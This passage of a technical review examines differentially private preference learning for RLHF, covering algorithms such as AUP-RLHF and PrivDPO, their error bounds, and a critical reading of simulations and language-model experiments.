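(d/ε)√(m/n)

for large m, leaving out γ and L. Without privacy it would be d/√(mn), which falls as m grows.

Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm called AUP-RLHF, in which a trusted holder sees the raw labels. It uses the fact that averaging the gradient over a person's m labels reduces its variation from person to person by a factor of about √m. Each training step works as follows.

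1. The holder computes every person's average gradient.
2. A noisy count checks whether most of these averages lie within a distance τ of each other, where τ is of order L/√m. If they don't, training stops.
3. The holder drops anyone whose average is close to fewer than half of the others and keeps anyone whose average is close to at least two thirds. In between, the chance of being kept rises steadily.
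4. The holder averages the remaining gradients and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to τ.

Ordinary clipping would need noise proportional to a fixed limit, no matter how many labels each person supplied. The algorithm runs on successive groups of people, each twice the size of the last, and starts each group from the previous group's result.

For well-spread features, the error in the weights is at most of order

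d/√(mn) + d^(3/2)/(√m · nε),

again leaving out γ, L and logarithms. The table compares the methods for d = 10, m = 20 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants. The fourth row uses objective perturbation, the central method for label privacy, with a budget of ε/20 per label.

| Method | Error at ε = 1 | Error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Randomise all 20 labels | 0.89 | 8.9 |
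| Randomise one label, discard 19 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| Objective perturbation | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| AUP-RLHF | 0.023 | 0.029 |

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement over randomising every label by a factor of m√n/√d, which is about 630 here, but this omits the ordinary statistical error. Including that error reduces the factor to about 39 at ε = 1 and 300 at ε = 0.1. Most of the improvement comes from trusting the holder with raw labels, since objective perturbation achieves much of it. Averaging within each person divides the privacy term by a further √m.

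Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order

d/√(mn) + √d/(√m · nε)

for small δ. The statistical terms match, but the privacy terms differ by a factor of d, which the paper lists as a limitation. When m = 1, this is the same gap that Chowdhury and colleagues left for label privacy, where the lower bound appears to be the loose one.

The theorem also requires an impractical amount of computation. The number of steps for each group is of order m² times the square of the number of people in it, and every step uses the whole group's data. The last group in the example has 5,000 people, so it needs about 10 billion passes over their data, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained for five passes in their experiments.

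The algorithm also relies on people's average gradients clustering together, which the theory justifies by assuming that everyone labels similar prompts according to the same reward. Someone who asks only medical questions, or whose values differ from most people's, may have an average far from the rest. The third step would then remove that person's preferences as outliers. If there are many such people, training may stop.

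A patient who has had 20 conversations about Parkinson's disease needs protection for all of the text. Cho and Sun's method can provide this if the holder divides the record budget by m and uses a δ small enough for the group. With mn records and a budget of ε/m, the corrected terms are

ηd/(mn) and ηd²/(n²ε²).

More conversations per person reduce the statistical term but not the privacy term. For 10,000 people, m = 20, d = 4,096 and η = ε = 1, the statistical term is 0.02 and the privacy term is 0.17, ignoring constants. The two terms become equal at about 82,000 people.

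### Adding noise to the policy updates

A private reward model doesn't protect the prompts that a developer uses to train the policy afterwards. If those prompts also come from users, the policy updates need their own noise. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025) presents an algorithm that balances this noise against the size of the trust region, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Sample-size bounds from He and Zhou cover learners that see a numerical reward for each response, which the reward model would supply in RLHF.

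In policy training, the model writes responses as it learns, so changing one prompt changes the next update and every response after it. Because this leaves no fixed set of records to compare, He and Zhou first had to adapt the definition of privacy. They treat the prompts as the dataset and require that replacing one barely changes the distribution of the final policy. Their algorithms use a fresh batch of prompts for every update. Since each prompt directly affects only one update, the whole run has the same privacy budget as a single update.

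For the basic policy-gradient method, the number of prompts that is enough to bring the gap in plain reward below g is of order

1/g⁴ + √d/(g³ε),

where d is now the number of policy weights. He and Zhou describe the cost of privacy as often lower-order, but the second term is smaller only when g is below ε/√d. For d = 4,096 and ε = 1, the terms are 10,000 and 64,000 at g = 0.1, and 100 million and 64 million at g = 0.01.

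These numbers are again for a fixed value of an eigenvalue, here the smallest one of the policy's Fisher information matrix. The theorem assumes that changing the weights in any direction changes the policy's log-probabilities by at least a minimum amount, which this eigenvalue measures. If the gradient of log π is never longer than G, the eigenvalue is at most G²/d. It appears to the fourth power in the first denominator and to the third power in the second, so when G is constant, the two terms contain hidden factors of at least d⁴ and d³.

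A second method, based on the natural policy gradient, avoids this assumption. It turns each update into a private regression that predicts how much better each response is than the policy's average. For policies and rewards that are linear in the same features, it needs order

d/g⁴ + d/(g³ε) + d/(g²ε²)

prompts, up to logarithms and the factor C for the comparison policy. At g = 0.1 and ε = 1, privacy adds about 11% to the total. The bound also contains the squared length of the largest update. He and Zhou note that the privacy noise can make this length grow as √d, which would add another factor of d to every term.

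Even without privacy, these bounds grow as 1/g⁴, compared with 1/g² for learning a reward from well-covered comparisons. He and Zhou give no matching lower bounds, so the difference may come from the algorithms or their analysis rather than from the problem itself.

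## What experiments with private preference data show

The theorems predict rates, such as a gap that falls as 1/n or a number of comparisons that grows as c(ε)². An experiment can test a rate only if it varies one quantity widely and holds the others fixed. Most experiments with private preference data test only the direction of an effect, such as whether the tuned model improves as ε grows.

### Simulations with a known reward

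In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true reward, so the suboptimality gap is easy to calculate. Chowdhury and colleagues report that simulations on synthetic data support their bounds on the error in the reward weights. Cho and Sun also measured the resulting policy's gap in a problem with random prompts, a small set of responses and three to nine reward weights.

The experiments compared three methods that protect whole records. The decoupled method, which the paper proposes, learns a private reward and then applies the Gibbs formula. Private DPO trains the policy directly with DP-SGD. Private two-stage RLHF uses DP-SGD both to learn a reward from half of the records and to update the policy on the other half. The table gives the average KL-regularised gap over 30 runs with seven reward weights, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

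| η | Comparisons | Untuned reference policy | Decoupled | Private DPO | Two-stage RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.056 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.270 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.12 |

At η = 0.5, private DPO did worse than the untuned reference policy in all 30 runs at every sample size. The decoupled method did worse than the reference policy in 26 of 30 runs with 100 comparisons, but in only 2 of 30 with 1,000.

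The decoupled method's advantage over private DPO depends on η. At η = 1 the two methods tie with 1,000 comparisons, and at η = 2 private DPO is clearly better with 100. Where the noise is added explains part of this pattern. If the policy is linear in the same features as the reward, its weights are η times the reward weights, so noise of length s in the reward weights becomes noise of length ηs in the policy weights. Private DPO adds noise directly to the policy weights. The gap is 1/η times a KL divergence that grows with the square of the noise, so the same noise increases the gap in proportion to η for the decoupled method and 1/η for private DPO. The two increases are equal at η = 1. This doesn't explain why the decoupled method is ahead again at η = 2 with 1,000 comparisons.

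Standard implementations use an η between 10 and 100, so the setting that most favours the decoupled method is unusual, although the comparison also depends on the scale of the rewards. Private DPO might also have done better with more tuning. The table uses a clipping limit of 2L, where L is the largest length of a feature vector. At η = 0.5, Cho and Sun also tried L and 4L, and found that raising the limit made both rival methods worse because it added noise. They didn't try limits below L.

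### The rate in the simulations

Cho and Sun say that their simulations confirm the predicted scaling, but the results match only its direction. The gap shrinks with n and ε and grows with the number of reward weights. Ten times as many comparisons reduce the decoupled method's gap only about fivefold at each η, whereas a 1/n rate would reduce it tenfold and the privacy term's 1/n² rate a hundredfold.

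One reason may be that the samples are too small for the theorem to apply. It requires at least (32L²/λ) ln(d/ρ) comparisons, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the feature differences and ρ is the allowed chance of failure. For the features in this simulation, L² is 5.3 and λ is at most 0.18, so a 5% chance of failure requires at least about 4,700 comparisons.

The results also give a rough idea of the constants that the bounds omit. Without privacy, the gap should be about ηd/n if the reference policy chooses evenly among four kinds of response, an assumption that reproduces the reference gaps in the table. This gives 0.007 at η = 1 with 1,000 comparisons, but the decoupled method's gap is 0.043 at ε = 1. Most of the difference appears to be privacy noise, because the gap falls to 0.020 at ε = 2. If the whole difference were proportional to 1/ε², the gap at ε = 2 would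 be 0.016, so the dependence on ε is roughly as predicted, though two points are weak evidence for a rate.

Ignoring constants, the privacy and statistical terms in the corrected bound are equal at d/ε², or 7 comparisons. In the simulation, privacy noise still causes about five times as much loss as statistical error at 1,000 comparisons. A crossover point calculated from a bound without constants can therefore be too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

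### Randomised labels with a 1-billion-parameter model

Wu and colleagues tested randomised response on the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 38,821 training pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They first trained the model to imitate preferred responses, then fitted a reward to randomised labels and tuned the policy with PPO at η = 10.

The table includes the effective sample size, n/c(ε)², which is an upper estimate because lopsided pairs lose more information.

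| Method | ε | Effective pairs | Win rate on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | – | – | 53.8% |
| Private method | 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private method | 0.5 | 2,330 | 55.4% |
| Private method | 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO without privacy | – | 38,821 | 70.4% |

The test set has 2,313 pairs, so each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point if the evaluation used all of them. The result at ε = 0.1 is indistinguishable from no preference tuning, which is unsurprising when a model of this size is trained on the equivalent of 97 labels. The 1.6-point gain at ε = 0.5 is also within sampling error, since it is roughly one standard error of the difference between two independent win rates. Only the 6.9-point gain at ε = 2 is clearly larger than sampling error. Wu and colleagues report one win rate per setting, so the variation between training runs is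 unknown.

They attribute the remaining gap with DPO to the randomised labels and to the method's pessimism. Their table has no run of the same method with true labels, so it can't separate the two causes. A rough extrapolation suggests that privacy accounts for little of the gap at ε = 2. Between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, the effective sample grew by a factor of 9.7 and the win rate rose by 5.3 points. Removing the randomisation would increase the effective sample by a further factor of only 1.7. If the win rate keeps rising by the same amount each time the effective sample doubles, the method would reach about 62% with true labels, 8 points below DPO.

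The rest may come from the policy training, which was short. PPO ran for 500 iterations of 16 responses each, or 8,000 in total, and cut each response off at 64 tokens. DPO trained directly on the full set of pairs.

A direct test of the factor c(ε)² would take little compute. If the theory is right, the same method trained on about 2,330 randomly chosen pairs with true labels should do about as well as it does on all 38,821 pairs at ε = 0.5. Pairs in which one response is strongly preferred would somewhat reduce the number of true-label pairs needed to match.

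The pipeline as a whole may not be private, because the first stage trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, which are identified using the true labels. The imitation set has 38,821 training examples, as many as there are preference pairs, which suggests that both come from the same records. If so, the first stage used every true label before the second stage randomised it. The experiment still measures how randomised labels affect preference tuning, but a developer who wanted the stated privacy guarantee would have to start from a model that had not been trained using the true labels.

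### Three ways to correct for flipped labels

Weng and colleagues tested whether three losses with the same proven rate perform similarly in practice: the likelihood of the reports, the corrected logarithmic loss and the squared loss.

They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of responses with safety labels. From 10,813 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, they chose 1,442 for training and treated the safe response as the preferred one. They fine-tuned GPT2-large on safe responses, randomised the preference labels at ε = 0.5, and trained the model further with each loss. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, compared each resulting model's answers to 170 new prompts with the fine-tuned model's answers.

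| Loss | Win rate over the fine-tuned model | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the reports | 61.45% | 2.81 |
| Corrected logarithmic loss | 61.95% | 2.50 |
| Squared loss | 61.64% | 2.25 |

The three results are within half a point of each other, as the theory predicts, but with five runs and 170 prompts, a real difference of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Each loss was also tested with only one privacy budget and one sample size, so the experiment can't show how quickly any of them improves.

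This experiment found a clear gain, while Wu and colleagues found none at ε = 0.1. By the same formula, the 1,442 randomised labels carry only about as much information as 86 true ones. But the task is much simpler, because every true label favours the safe response. After randomisation, about 900 labels still favour the safe response and about 540 favour the unsafe one, so the learner only has to pick up one broad distinction that all the pairs share. The further training may also have improved the judge's assessment of the model regardless of the labels. Running the same training with completely random labels would show how much of the gain comes from the preferences.

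Weng and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,697 pairs of responses about financial decisions. GPT-4o generated the pairs, and the low-risk response was always the preferred one. The win rates were again similar, at about 64% to 66%. The fine-tuning data came from the preferred responses in the same dataset, so the true labels had again shaped the model before they were randomised.

### Private rewards and private policies on Gemma

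Cho and Sun's language-model experiment protects whole conversations. They used Gemma-2B-IT, a public instruction-following model from Google, with 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF for training and another 8,000 for testing. For their own method, they froze the model and trained a linear reward with 2,049 parameters. For private DPO and two-stage RLHF, they trained 102,400 weights added to the model's last block.

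| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private two-stage RLHF | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Each number is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score, averaged over three runs. The score is the learned reward in the first row and the total log-probability that the policy gives to each response in the other two. Total log-probability tends to be lower for longer responses, whatever their quality, so a policy can write good answers and still rank pairs badly by this measure. DPO's implied reward, η⁻¹ log(π/π_ref), would have been a closer match to the first row, because dividing by the reference policy's probability removes much of the effect of length.

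The private reward's accuracy rises by only 0.8 points when the privacy budget ε quadruples, about one and a half standard errors given the variation between runs. Cho and Sun think that the frozen features limit what a linear reward can learn, so reducing the noise doesn't help much. This is plausible, but testing it requires a non-private linear reward for comparison. If that reward also scored about 60%, privacy would barely reduce accuracy here, whereas a score of 70% would mean that privacy reduces accuracy substantially even at ε = 2.

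The table also doesn't measure the policies that the private reward would produce. Cho and Sun illustrate such policies with one prompt, the conversation about a co-founder's home address, in which the user then asks for a phone number. With the reward trained at ε = 1, choosing the best of 2 or 4 responses returned an invented phone number, and choosing the best of 8, 16 or 32 returned a refusal. A larger set of responses is more likely to include a refusal, but a single prompt can't show how often the private reward scores it highest.

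### Noise along one direction

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) uses the largest models in these studies. Its method, PrivDPO, protects only the preference label.

The privacy mechanism relies on the fact that a record's label changes only the multiplier on its DPO gradient. Let z be the current policy's implied reward for the first response minus its implied reward for the second. The gradient is −(1 − σ(z))∇z if the person preferred the first response and σ(z)∇z if they preferred the second. The vector ∇z depends on the text and the current policy but not on this record's label. If the policy gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, for example, the multipliers are −0.2 and 0.8. The mechanism therefore has to hide only which multiplier applies, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient for every weight.

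PrivDPO does this by multiplying each record's loss by a random factor, chosen so that the average gradient stays correct. This doesn't require a separate gradient for each record, so it works with ordinary training software. DP-SGD, by contrast, has to clip each record's gradient separately, and for a model with more than 30 billion parameters, one such gradient takes over 100 gigabytes of memory.

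Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on three benchmarks with Llama, Pythia and Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They report that it consistently outperformed existing private methods, and that they could tune a 32-billion-parameter model without notable loss of quality or training efficiency. This is good evidence that label privacy is practical for large models, but ranking methods doesn't test how the loss depends on n or ε.

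Jiang and colleagues describe randomised response as a weaker alternative because flipped labels bias DPO. The three losses that Weng and colleagues compared already correct for this bias, so they are the most informative baselines for PrivDPO. PrivDPO's guarantee applies to each record separately, so it can't preserve more information about a label than randomised response does with the same privacy budget. Any advantage must therefore come from how the training uses that information. If PrivDPO also draws new random factors on each pass through the data, three passes at ε = 1 use a total budget of 3 under the simplest accounting rule, whereas a developer can reuse randomised labels without using any more of the budget.

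### Dimension, coverage and crossover points

None of the language-model experiments varies the dimension d. In their simulations, Cho and Sun vary it only from 3 to 9, and they describe the result as qualitatively consistent with the theory. They don't estimate whether the gap grows as d or d², although this determines how much data a private reward needs at the dimensions of real models. They could test this with data they already have by projecting Gemma's 2,048 features down to, say, 64 and 512.

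The effect of coverage is also untested. The simulated reference policy seems to choose evenly among the responses, so the data cover every response well and a pessimistic learner has little to gain. Wu and colleagues designed their method for poor coverage, but ran it on one dataset and didn't compare it with a version without pessimism. A useful experiment would be to make good responses progressively rarer in the training pairs and check whether the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to C.

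An experiment needs runs on both sides of a crossover point to detect it. For 2,048 features, the corrected bound for record privacy puts the crossover at about 8,200 comparisons when ε = 0.5 and 205,000 when ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Cho and Sun's 32,000 training pairs lie between these numbers, so adding runs at ε = 0.1 and without privacy would be a first test. The simulations suggest that the true crossover may require many more comparisons, in which case even the run at ε = 0.5 would perform much worse than the non-private one.
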